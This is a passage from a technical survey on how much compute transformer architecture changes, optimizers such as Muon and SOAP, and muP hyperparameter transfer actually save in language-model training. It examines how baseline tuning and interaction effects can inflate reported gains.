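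Sanderson and colleagues also derived a figure of 1.7x for rotary encoding from published models. They compared BERT, which has 110 million parameters, with a rotary model that they list at 65 million. Both had trained for 100,000 steps and performed comparably on a set of language tasks, so the gain is the ratio of their sizes. This assumes that the models' scores were nearly equal, and a small difference could change the multiplier a lot.

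Gundlach and colleagues describe their 1.44x as consistent with an earlier estimate of 10% to 30%, but that range comes from different comparisons. In *rotary embeddings*, the open-source AI research group EleutherAI compared rotary encoding with a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-3, and with the relative encoding in Google's T5, but not with sinusoidal encoding. The group also found that rotary encoding added 1% to 3% to running time, so the gain is slightly smaller in hours than in training steps.

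### Reverting four components together

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with GeLU, sinusoidal encoding, post-norm LayerNorm and an older learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55x as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33x.

They explain the difference with an analogy. If someone put the engine of a Model T, Ford's early mass-produced car, into a modern car, the engine might perform far worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing each modern part in turn and multiplying the losses would then exaggerate how much cars have improved. Similarly, a modern transformer with one old component may be a worse design than a transformer with only old components.

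The 1.33x figure probably overstates the effect, however. It comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while the separate gains come from training runs at a single size. When Gundlach and colleagues also used individual training curves for the combined comparison, the modern transformer's advantage was 2.7x. On a logarithmic scale, that is 78% of the predicted gain, compared with 23% for the fitted figure.

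Changing pre-norm to post-norm alone multiplies the compute needed by 1.87. If the lower number is right and reverting everything multiplies it by only 1.33, then reverting the remaining components in a post-norm model must reduce the compute needed by about 29%. Older components may suit post-norm a little better, but a reduction that large seems doubtful. A total of 2.7x is easier to believe, because the remaining components would then multiply the compute needed by a further 1.44, against a predicted 1.90.

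The comparison with the LSTM shows a similar gap, with a measured gain of 7.9x and a predicted gain of 21.7x. This adds little independent evidence, because both figures come mostly from the same roughly sixfold gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer. They differ in whether that gain is multiplied by the measured 1.33x or the predicted 3.55x for the step from the retro to the modern transformer. Individual training curves give a gain of 5.9x from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Dividing by their 2.7x gain for the retro-to-modern step leaves 2.2x for the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Multiplying 2.2 by 3.55 gives a predicted total of about 7.8x, not far above 5.9x.

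Gundlach and colleagues treat the combined gain as scale-invariant because the two transformers have nearly equal scaling exponents, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.093 for the modern one. But even with this small difference, the gain would grow by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute and roughly double between their experiments and a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The published exponents have only three decimal places, so the growth could easily be somewhat faster or slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal post that draws partly on the same paper, guesses that all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 brought perhaps 10x beyond the transformer itself. That category is broader and includes optimizers.

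### Three values for the same finding

The value of a component also depends on the recipe it is added to. Suppose an old recipe needs 120 units of compute to reach a certain loss. Better normalization alone reduces this to 100 units, better position encoding alone to 80, and both together to 40. The total gain is 3x, but there are several ways to divide it between the two components.

| Method | Normalization | Position encoding | Product |
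|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the modern recipe | 80/40 = 2.0x | 100/40 = 2.5x | 5.0x |
| Add to the old recipe | 120/100 = 1.2x | 120/80 = 1.5x | 1.8x |
| Average over both orders | 1.55x | 1.94x | 3.0x |

The last row gives the Shapley value, an average that researchers also used to divide credit for the field's overall progress. Here it averages logarithms, so the value for normalization is the square root of 2.0 × 1.2, or 1.55.

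Removing normalization from the modern recipe gives 2.0x, which is its worth to a developer who already has everything else. This is the right number for estimating how much an up-to-date competitor would gain by learning about the method. Adding normalization to the old recipe gives 1.2x, its worth to researchers who didn't yet have the better position encoding. The method's inventors would probably have reported a similar number. The Shapley value of 1.55x divides credit for the total gain so that the shares multiply to exactly 3x. It can be useful in a history of the field, but neither the modern developer nor the earlier researchers would save 1.55x by adopting normalization.

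In this example, each component works better when the other is present, so removing them one at a time overstates their combined gain and adding them one at a time understates it. If both mainly fixed the same weakness, the errors would be reversed. Gundlach and colleagues call their gains "sub-multiplicative", meaning that the product of the individual gains is larger than the total. Because they measured each gain by removing a component, this means that the modern components work better together, not that they interfere with one another.

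*Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) found that SwiGLU made training a vision model unstable without QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys before attention compares them. The model either failed to converge or needed a much lower learning rate. With QK-Norm, training was stable, but SwiGLU improved performance only marginally. QK-Norm would look indispensable if it were removed from the finished model, although it might matter less in a version with GeLU.

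Sanderson and colleagues tested additions to an older recipe. In the smaller model, LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48x, slightly less than the 3.65x obtained by multiplying their separate gains. In the larger model, the combined gain fell by almost half, to 1.80x, again slightly below the product of 1.92x. The paper nevertheless suggests that the components may cooperate. Josephson, one of the researchers, gives the combined gain as 3.5x for a model with about 165 million parameters, but the paper reports that figure for the model with about 50 million.

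Newer evidence also suggests that interactions are fairly small. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested combinations of five changes in a small language model: mixture-of-experts, the Muon optimizer, a hybrid attention design, extra normalization and a gate on the attention output. The gains mostly added up, and the small interactions reappeared when Sengupta repeated the runs with a different random seed. The repeated runs also revealed benefits that had looked like noise in the first statistical analysis. The retro transformer involved different components, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but Sengupta's make it look unlikely that small gains mostly cancel out as a general rule.

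Measuring every interaction soon becomes impractical. A Shapley calculation for the four changes in the retro transformer would need 16 recipes, and one for Sengupta's five would need 32, not counting repeated runs or separate tuning.

### Whether a gain survives in another codebase

A multiplier measured in one laboratory is useful to another only if the method works there too. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested this at Google in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. They reimplemented more than 40 published modifications in a single codebase, applied them to a transformer with 223 million parameters, and evaluated the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement.

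Most of the successful changes were minor (such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm), added parameters or ran more slowly, or had been developed in the same codebase. Even SwiGLU had some advantage of this kind, because its inventor, Noam Shazeer, was one of the paper's authors.

To check whether they had implemented the methods badly, Narang and colleagues asked the developers of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They had also kept the same training settings for every method. To test whether this mattered, they tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its original result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182.

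They argue that a useful modification shouldn't depend heavily on tuning. That standard is reasonable for someone choosing a method to adopt quickly, but it can hide real gains. For example, the modified transformer of Chen and colleagues lost its better scaling exponent when it used the standard model's settings.

The published losses can also be roughly converted into training time. Between 65,536 and 524,288 steps, the standard transformer's loss fell from 2.182 to 1.838, an average of 0.115 per doubling of steps. SwiGLU's final loss was 0.049 lower than the standard model's, equivalent to training for about 1.34x as many steps, and RMSNorm's was 0.017 lower, equivalent to about 1.11x. Both multipliers are probably underestimates, because loss falls more slowly late in training. They assume a fixed model size, so they aren't compute-optimal gains, but RMSNorm's is close to the 1.09x that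 Gundlach and colleagues found in a much smaller model.

### Retesting at one to three billion parameters

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer methods. They trained a baseline model and 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens, and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. Six modifications appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven were indistinguishable from the baseline.

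With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained statistically significant: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward layers. All three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with HybridNorm failed.

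Softpick raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%, but even this result isn't certain. The noise estimate comes from only three baseline runs. Comparing these directly with three Softpick runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 if the correction for 19 tests applies here too.

A modification that fails such a test may still be useful. Zhao and colleagues treat improvements below about half a percentage point as noise, so they could easily miss a small but real compute gain. They trained seven of the more promising versions at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The best of these had been within the noise at the smaller size, while Softpick fell from first place to sixth. But they ran only one baseline at 3 billion parameters, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they were.

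Measuring these gains by loss alone could also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing attention's usual weighting formula with a simpler one, the sigmoid, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points. Five years earlier, Narang and colleagues found that a method called transparent attention raised the loss by 2% but lowered the score on a set of language-understanding tasks from 71.7 to 54.3. In both cases, a multiplier calculated from the loss would show only a modest inefficiency, even though the model did much worse on the benchmarks.

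Gains may not carry over to other kinds of data either. In *ViT-5* (2026), a study of image classifiers at three sizes, replacing GeLU with SwiGLU lowered accuracy by an average of 0.42 percentage points, and removing rotary encoding lowered it by 0.24. In the same study, some components mattered more in small models and others in large ones.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a public system for testing architectures that addresses several of these problems. Researchers would compare a new design with a baseline at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then train a billion-parameter model on about 160 billion tokens. They would also publish their failed trials, which companies rarely do. For a small change, they could reuse the baseline's settings and train one model per budget. The most thorough option varies model size, learning rate and batch size together. It tests four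 to six sizes at each budget, with 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size, so measuring one architecture takes 320 to 480 training runs.

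## Optimizers: from claims of 2x to measured gains near 1.1x

Developers of new optimizers often claim a gain of about 2x, which is more than most changes to normalization or activation functions bring. Other researchers have usually measured smaller gains. In the most thorough retest, researchers found that the best optimizers were 1.1x to 1.4x ahead of the standard one. They attributed most of the difference between claimed and measured gains to how carefully earlier researchers had tuned the standard optimizer. Some newer results are higher.

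### How the optimizers differ

After each batch of training text, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest method, multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to get the update. Most versions add momentum, a running average of recent gradients that smooths out noise.

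AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. For a parameter w, with m for the average gradient and v for the average squared gradient, the rule is

w_new = w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero with a strength set by λ.

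AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most of a transformer's parameters belong to large matrices. Matrix-based optimizers use this structure. Muon starts from the momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the update along each. Muon drops Σ and uses approximately UVᵀ, so strengths of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another would both become about 1. Computing the decomposition exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications.

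SOAP instead records how gradients are correlated across the rows and columns of each matrix. It rotates the gradient into coordinates where these correlations mostly disappear, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back.

### The claims and their baselines

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) collects the published gains over AdamW and examines why its own measurements were lower.

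| Optimizer | Claimed gain | Explanation offered by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 1.4x | Close to their own result; its developers tuned AdamW separately |
| Muon (Kimi's developers) | 2x | Low learning rate for AdamW |
| Sophia | 2x | Low learning rate for AdamW, partly because of imperfect data shuffling |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW, FOCUS, Block-wise Learning Rate Adam | 2x | Baselines similar to Sophia's |
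| SPlus | 2x | Learning rate held constant throughout training |
| SWAN | 2x | Less data than the compute-optimal amount |
| DION | 3x | Less data than the compute-optimal amount |

Many of these baselines followed the GPT-3 recipe, which sets a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. In their experiments, the best rate for a model with 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times higher. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have shown a gain of nearly 2x if its developers had tuned it well and compared it with AdamW at the old learning rate.

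Estimates for Muon vary the most. It gave a gain of about 1.3x in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. The developers of the Kimi models later reported 2x, while Essential AI found only 1.1x to 1.2x. Wen and colleagues point out that Kimi's developers gave AdamW learning rates of only 0.0008 to 0.0009 for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi's developers chose the low rate to make it easier to carry settings over from AdamW to Muon. In another comparison, they measured the loss before the learning rate had fully decayed. They went on to train their large Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon.

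### Tuning eleven optimizers

Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on Llama-style models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics at Chinchilla ratios of 1 to 8, and measured the final loss on C4 web text. They tuned the optimizers in three phases.

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. AdamW had eight settings to tune, including the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length and batch size.
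2. For six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale. AdamW had four of these, and Muon had just one, the learning rate.
3. They fitted formulas to the best settings and used them to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size and a ratio of 1 improved the loss by no more than about 0.003 over the predicted settings.

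They measured the gain in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at different amounts of data D:

L(D) = E + B × D^(−b)

If another optimizer reaches some loss with D tokens and AdamW would need D′ tokens on the curve, the gain is D′/D. Since the model size is the same, this is also the ratio of training compute, excluding the compute used for the optimizer's updates.

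### A gain that shrinks with scale

No optimizer did better than 1.4x. Matrix-based methods did best on the smaller models, at around 1.3x, while methods that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2x. Sophia, with a claimed gain of 2x, brought no significant improvement on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

The gains were smaller for the largest model. Repeating the calculation for Muon from the published losses at a Chinchilla ratio of 8 gives:

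| Parameters | AdamW's loss | Muon's loss | Difference | Gain in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.022 | 1.4x |
| 300 million | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.011 | 1.2x |
| 520 million | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.013 | 1.3x |
| 1.2 billion | 2.752 | 2.748 | 0.004 | 1.1x |

The decline isn't perfectly steady, and the gain in the last row rests on a loss difference barely larger than 0.003, which Wen and colleagues treated as negligible during tuning. An error of 0.003 in either loss could put the gain anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 1.2x. At a ratio of 1, where the loss difference was 0.019, the same model size gives a gain of about 1.2x.

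At 1.2 billion parameters and a ratio of 8, SOAP and Nesterov AdamW, a version of AdamW with a small change to its momentum, both reached a loss of 2.749. The matrix-based methods had therefore lost nearly all their advantage over Nesterov AdamW. Average benchmark scores did not improve either, with AdamW at 67.15%, Muon at 66.98% and Nesterov AdamW at 66.70%.

Even 1.1x may overstate the compute-equivalent gain, because it is based only on the extra data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. At a Chinchilla ratio of 8, making the model larger lowers the loss more efficiently than adding data. Under Wen and colleagues' scaling law for AdamW, a model about 3% larger, trained on the same number of tokens, would reach the same loss. The compute gain is then about 1.03x, although a developer who needs to keep the model small would still value the saving in tokens.

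Wen and colleagues also fitted separate scaling laws for AdamW and Muon, which predict that Muon will do slightly worse at 7 billion parameters and a ratio of 1. This is weak evidence because the predicted losses, 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, differ by less than the typical errors of the fits, 0.003 and 0.005. The two laws also have different irreducible losses, 1.73 and 1.81, although irreducible loss should depend on the text and not on the optimizer.

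The tuning at 1.2 billion parameters wasn't quite equal either. AdamW got a full search at a ratio of 1, while the other optimizers relied mostly on predicted settings. With its predicted settings, SOAP reached a loss of 2.940 at that ratio, well behind AdamW's 2.905, though it beat AdamW at every higher ratio. A few poor predictions like this could make a constant gain appear to shrink.

### Rankings that change

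The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon led at ratios of 1 to 4, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, matched or beat it at 8. At a ratio of 16, SOAP beat Muon by only 0.001 in loss at both 130 million and 300 million parameters. Wen and colleagues write that Nesterov AdamW also beat Muon in the smaller model, but their tables show this only for the worse of Muon's two learning rates. Muon's losses at the two rates were 3.202 and 3.192, and Nesterov AdamW's loss was 3.200.

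The ranking of two optimizers can even change during a single pair of runs. Most developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which makes the loss fall quickly, and some optimizers benefit more than others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell. They recommend comparing only finished runs, since an optimizer that is ahead halfway through may end up behind.

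A 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the methods differently, with MARS and AdEMAMix, two relatives of AdamW, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce that noise.

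Both groups probably chose batch sizes to suit their available hardware. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used one to eight processors, while Wen and colleagues had the equivalent of about twelve, which take larger batches to use fully. In Semenov and colleagues' larger experiments, with 720 million parameters and batches of a million tokens, the remaining difference may come from tuning. Their learning rates were 0.001 to 0.002, mostly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar size. This account comes from Wen and colleagues, who are one side of the disagreement and describe it as an initial investigation.

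### Scaling laws with shared exponents

In a newer study, *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues found larger gains. They trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They first fitted a separate Chinchilla formula for each optimizer, then refitted it repeatedly, leaving out one training run each time. The constants varied widely. For AdamW, the constant in the parameter term was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, although the predicted losses hardly moved. Different combinations of constants and exponents fit the same runs almost equally well, so comparing two optimizers' exponents means little.

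They therefore fitted the formula once, to AdamW, and gave every other optimizer only two numbers of its own:

L = A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β + E

An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two, and ρ_N is the equivalent multiplier for parameters. Volkova and colleagues fitted both approaches to models below a billion parameters and used them to predict the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law's error was less than half that of the other approach.

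| Optimizer | ρ_D, OLMo models | ρ_D, Llama models | Time factor, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

Compute is about 6ND, so an optimizer with factors ρ_N and ρ_D performs like AdamW with ρ_N × ρ_D times the compute, as long as the developer divides the budget optimally between parameters and data. This product is the optimizer's compute-equivalent gain. Every ρ_N was close to 1, so the gains are close to ρ_D. Muon's gain is about 2.0x for the OLMo models and 1.4x for the Llama models, and SOAP's gains are about 2.4x and 1.7x, respectively.

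Several of these gains exceed Wen and colleagues' maximum of 1.4x, possibly again because of the tuning. Volkova and colleagues chose most settings with a 50-million-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate at larger sizes. According to Wen and colleagues, that is enough for Muon but not for AdamW, which also needs new values for warmup, weight decay and batch size. In their search at 1.2 billion parameters, leaving AdamW's weight decay at 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.2 increased the loss by 0.011. On their curve for AdamW, making up that difference takes about 10% more tokens, roughly as much as Muon saved in their longest runs.

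Volkova and colleagues tuned both families of models in the same way, so tuning doesn't explain the large difference between them. The families differed in both architecture and training data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of architecture from those of data. The shared law also fits the OLMo results less well, with errors for the other optimizers about 20 times AdamW's. Because the law gives each optimizer a single data factor for all model sizes, it isn't a good test of whether the gain shrinks as models grow. Volkova and colleagues cite work by Qiu and others which found that optimizer gains can disappear when researchers scale the settings incorrectly, so the question remains open.

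### Batches of up to 100 million tokens

Large developers train with much larger batches than those in these experiments. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, compared the optimizers on a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion. As the batch grew from the study's standard 25 million tokens to as many as 100 million, AdamW became less stable and less efficient, while Muon and SOAP continued to train well.

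At the standard batch size, Muon also beat AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. It scored 58.2 against 54.5 on MMLU-Pro and 82.5 against 79.7 on mathematics, with no difference in coding. This run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 40 times as much as Wen and colleagues' longest run, so Muon's advantage evidently doesn't always vanish at large scale. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while using twice the batch size. It averaged higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Khona and colleagues increased the batch size gradually in the Muon run but not in the AdamW run.

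They don't report a compute multiplier, and a multiplier would miss part of the benefit. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens and 40,000 with batches of 75 million. Both runs require nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but a developer with enough processors can work on the larger batches in parallel and finish much sooner. An optimizer that tolerates large batches can therefore be valuable even if it saves no FLOPs.

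Scaling up also exposed a fault in SOAP that had not appeared in small experiments. The standard implementation recalculates its rotation only every ten steps or so and leaves out the latest gradient. This made the loss oscillate before settling in a model with 621 million parameters, and made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient, and they made training more stable still with a better estimate of the correlations. The revised SOAP then did slightly better than Muon.

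To save tuning, they scaled each optimizer's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's and reused the learning rates. They therefore didn't search for the best rate for each optimizer, a weakness that Wen and colleagues warn about. The results are good evidence that Muon and SOAP work at this scale, but they don't establish how much of the advantage would remain if each optimizer had its own best settings.

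### Savings in tokens and savings in time

Wen and colleagues compare tokens instead of time because earlier work had reduced the extra time for matrix-based methods to less than 10% per step. Yu, Heo and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026). They trained a 760-million-parameter model for about 30,000 steps with each optimizer, tuning the learning rates and using three random seeds. Muon took 1.15 times as long as AdamW, and SOAP took 2.31 times as long. SOAP reached a lower final loss than AdamW (2.791 against 2.847), but it needed 2.15 times AdamW's total time to match AdamW's final loss.

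The 2.15 figure is somewhat unfair to SOAP. SOAP matched AdamW's loss about 93% of the way through its run, on a schedule designed for the full number of steps. A shorter run that lowered the learning rate sooner would probably have reached that loss earlier. To save any time, though, SOAP would have to reach it in less than 43% of AdamW's steps. Yu and colleagues were also promoting a version of SOAP that uses fewer resources, which gave them a reason to emphasize how many the original uses. They put the original's optimizer memory at about 4.5 times AdamW's.

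Volkova and colleagues' timings were more favorable. On eight Nvidia H100 processors, SOAP's data factor of 2.57 became a time factor of 1.44. Muon's fell from 2.08 to 1.01, but the fit based on time also gave Muon a parameter factor of 1.22, so it probably still had some advantage. Such timings depend heavily on the software and hardware. They also depend on batch size, because the optimizer does its extra work once per batch, so larger batches mean less extra work per token.

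### AdamW against SGD

AdamW's advantage over the older SGD is equally sensitive to the settings. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67x in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They took SGD's momentum and weight decay from a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues, which had found only a very small gap between the two optimizers when the settings are well chosen. Before that study, many researchers had considered SGD inherently worse for transformers. The two optimizers had similar scaling exponents, which suggests that the gain stays constant with scale, although training with SGD was noticeably less stable.

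The 1.67x figure probably understates AdamW's value to a large developer. Gundlach and colleagues used batches of about 8,000 tokens (64 passages of 128 tokens each) and found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD with batches of more than 128 passages. NVIDIA's standard batch is about 3,000 times larger than theirs. If SGD fails at that size, no amount of extra compute would let it match AdamW under the same conditions, so the multiplier would be undefined.

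### What a fair baseline requires

Imperfect settings make any method need more compute than it should. If this penalty is a factor of T_old for the old method and T_new for the new one, the gain that an experiment measures is approximately

measured gain = true gain × T_old/T_new

Suppose a new optimizer is really worth 1.1x, its developers tune it perfectly, and the old recipe wastes 45% of its compute. Then T_old is about 1.8 and the measured gain is 2x. Tuning AdamW would have produced most of that gain. A developer whose recipe is already well tuned would save only about 9% of its compute by switching, rather than the half that a 2x gain implies.

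Wen and colleagues' results for the 130-million-parameter model show how easily a poorly tuned baseline can inflate an optimizer's measured gain. At a Chinchilla ratio of 1, doubling AdamW's batch size from its best value raised the loss from 3.529 to 3.611, an increase larger than the difference between AdamW and Muon. On the fitted curve, AdamW with the larger batch needs about 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. If Muon had kept its own best batch size, its 1.4x gain would then have looked like 2x.

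Comparing optimizers at identical settings is still unfair. In the study, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so any shared value favors one of them. A fair test requires tuning each optimizer, including its batch size, separately and with similar effort, and retuning at least the sensitive settings as the model grows. It should also compare finished runs at several model sizes and amounts of data, and report time as well as tokens. SOAP's developers tuned AdamW independently before claiming a 1.4x gain. Wen and colleagues measured 1.2x to 1.3x when they retested it at 300 million and 520 million parameters, the closest agreement for any of the published claims.

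## Stability and hyperparameter transfer: value that a multiplier misses

A fair test of an optimizer needs good hyperparameter settings at every model size, and finding them takes compute that a multiplier usually leaves out. A multiplier is also based only on runs that finish. Some findings barely lower the loss for a fixed amount of compute, but they reduce the compute needed to find good settings for a large run or make the run less likely to fail. Researchers can value such a finding by the tuning compute it saves, the failed runs it prevents or the largest run it makes possible, and these measures can give very different results.

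### How settings carry over to a wider model

A model's width is how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token. Under the standard rules for initial weights and learning rates, the best learning rate changes with width. Settings tuned on a small model may therefore make a large one diverge, meaning its loss shoots up and training fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains why with a tiny network of width n, which multiplies its input by n weights U, multiplies the results by n weights V, and adds them up. One training step adds a multiple of U to V, so the change in the output includes the sum of the squares of U. That sum has n terms, so it is 32 times larger at a width of 8,192 than at 256.

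Lowering the learning rate everywhere prevents this, but then the embedding layer hardly learns in a wide model, because it only looks up each token's entry and doesn't add anything up across the width. Maximal-update parametrization (muP) instead gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule, so that a training step changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. With the Adam optimizer, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the hidden and output layers and leaves the embedding layer's rate unchanged. muP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors instead of its square root. A developer can then tune a narrow proxy model and copy its settings to the wide one.

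### Tuning compute saved

The best-known test in the 2022 paper involved a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained a proxy with about 40 million parameters 467 times using random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. As a share of the compute for the final run, the search took

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

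which the paper rounds up to 7%. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the same search would have taken only 0.25%. How much compute it saved depends on what the developer would have done instead:

| Alternative to the proxy search | Tuning compute, relative to the final run | Total saving from muP |
|---|---|---|
| The same 467 trials at full width | 10.9x | 11.2x |
| Five trials at full width, 16 billion tokens each | 0.27x | 1.2x |
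| No tuning | 0 | 0.94x |

The last column is calculated as if the final models were equally good. The 11.2x is unrealistic because nobody would run 467 trials at full width, and the 0.94x doesn't account for the harm that bad settings can do.

The tuned model performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took almost twice as much compute. Not all of that gain can be credited to muP, because the new model also used a different position encoding, a different learning-rate schedule and more precise arithmetic, and the researchers' own baseline kept the old position encoding by mistake. A smaller translation experiment gives a cleaner comparison. With equal tuning compute, 64 trials on a quarter-width model led to a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for five trials at full width. Tuning on the smaller model was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile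 score of 35.27 against 33.62, a bigger difference than in the medians.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) derives when tuning a small model beats direct tuning for the same compute. Suppose that, as width n grows, the loss approaches its infinite-width value as n^(−α) and the best settings approach their final values as n^(−β). Near the optimum, an error in the settings raises the loss by roughly the square of the error, so copying settings from a model of width n raises the loss by about n^(−2β). As compute grows, transfer eventually beats direct tuning if this penalty shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires β > α/2.

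With one setting to tune and α = β = 1, their formulas imply that a 10,000-fold larger budget shrinks the remaining gap 100-fold with transfer and 40-fold with direct tuning. The value of transfer therefore grows with scale, like the gain from a steeper scaling law. But muP doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. In one artificial task, the best learning rate stayed the same as the network got wider, then jumped at a width of 8,192.

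Large runs also differ from small ones in more than width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found only a small penalty when copying the learning rate from a 58-million-parameter model, but the best rate did not carry over to longer training at a fixed batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best rate falls as the 0.32 power of the number of tokens, the same exponent earlier researchers had measured for AdamW. By that rule, a rate tuned on 16 billion tokens would be about 2.6 times too high for 300 billion.

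### Tests against simpler rules

It is less clear than it was in 2022 that developers need muP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) identified four differences between muP and a standard setup that already lowers the learning rate as width grows. It tested all 16 combinations of these differences on models with up to about a billion parameters. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate alone made hyperparameters transfer about as well in the standard setup as in muP.

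Their results also show why an ordinary multiplier would miss most of the benefit. With 20 tokens per parameter, most of the combinations had almost no loss penalty at large width when well tuned, so the multiplier would be close to 1. In a separate comparison with a fixed number of steps, the error in predicting the standard setup's losses was about three times muP's. A developer who can do only one large run may care a great deal about how predictable its loss is.

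muP can even have a multiplier below 1. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested it on models of user behavior with about 10 million to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied by a factor of two across sizes with muP and a factor of five without it, but the default setup had the lower loss at every size.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP with a formula fitted to small experiments. They trained four sizes of mixture-of-experts model at seven learning rates each and found that the best rate was about

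38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens. The formula produced a better model than muP at both sizes. After a final training phase on high-quality text, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the formula and 42.2% with muP.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how much compute either method saved, but their search settings allow a rough estimate of how much each search used. If compute is estimated as total parameters times tokens, the runs behind the formula took about 92% as much as the final 12-billion-parameter run. The muP search covered seven learning rates and seven initial weight scales on a 2-billion-parameter proxy. It took about 93% as much as the final run if they varied the two settings separately, or 3.3 times as much if they tried every combination. Both searches took far more than 7%, though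 developers could reuse the results for later models.

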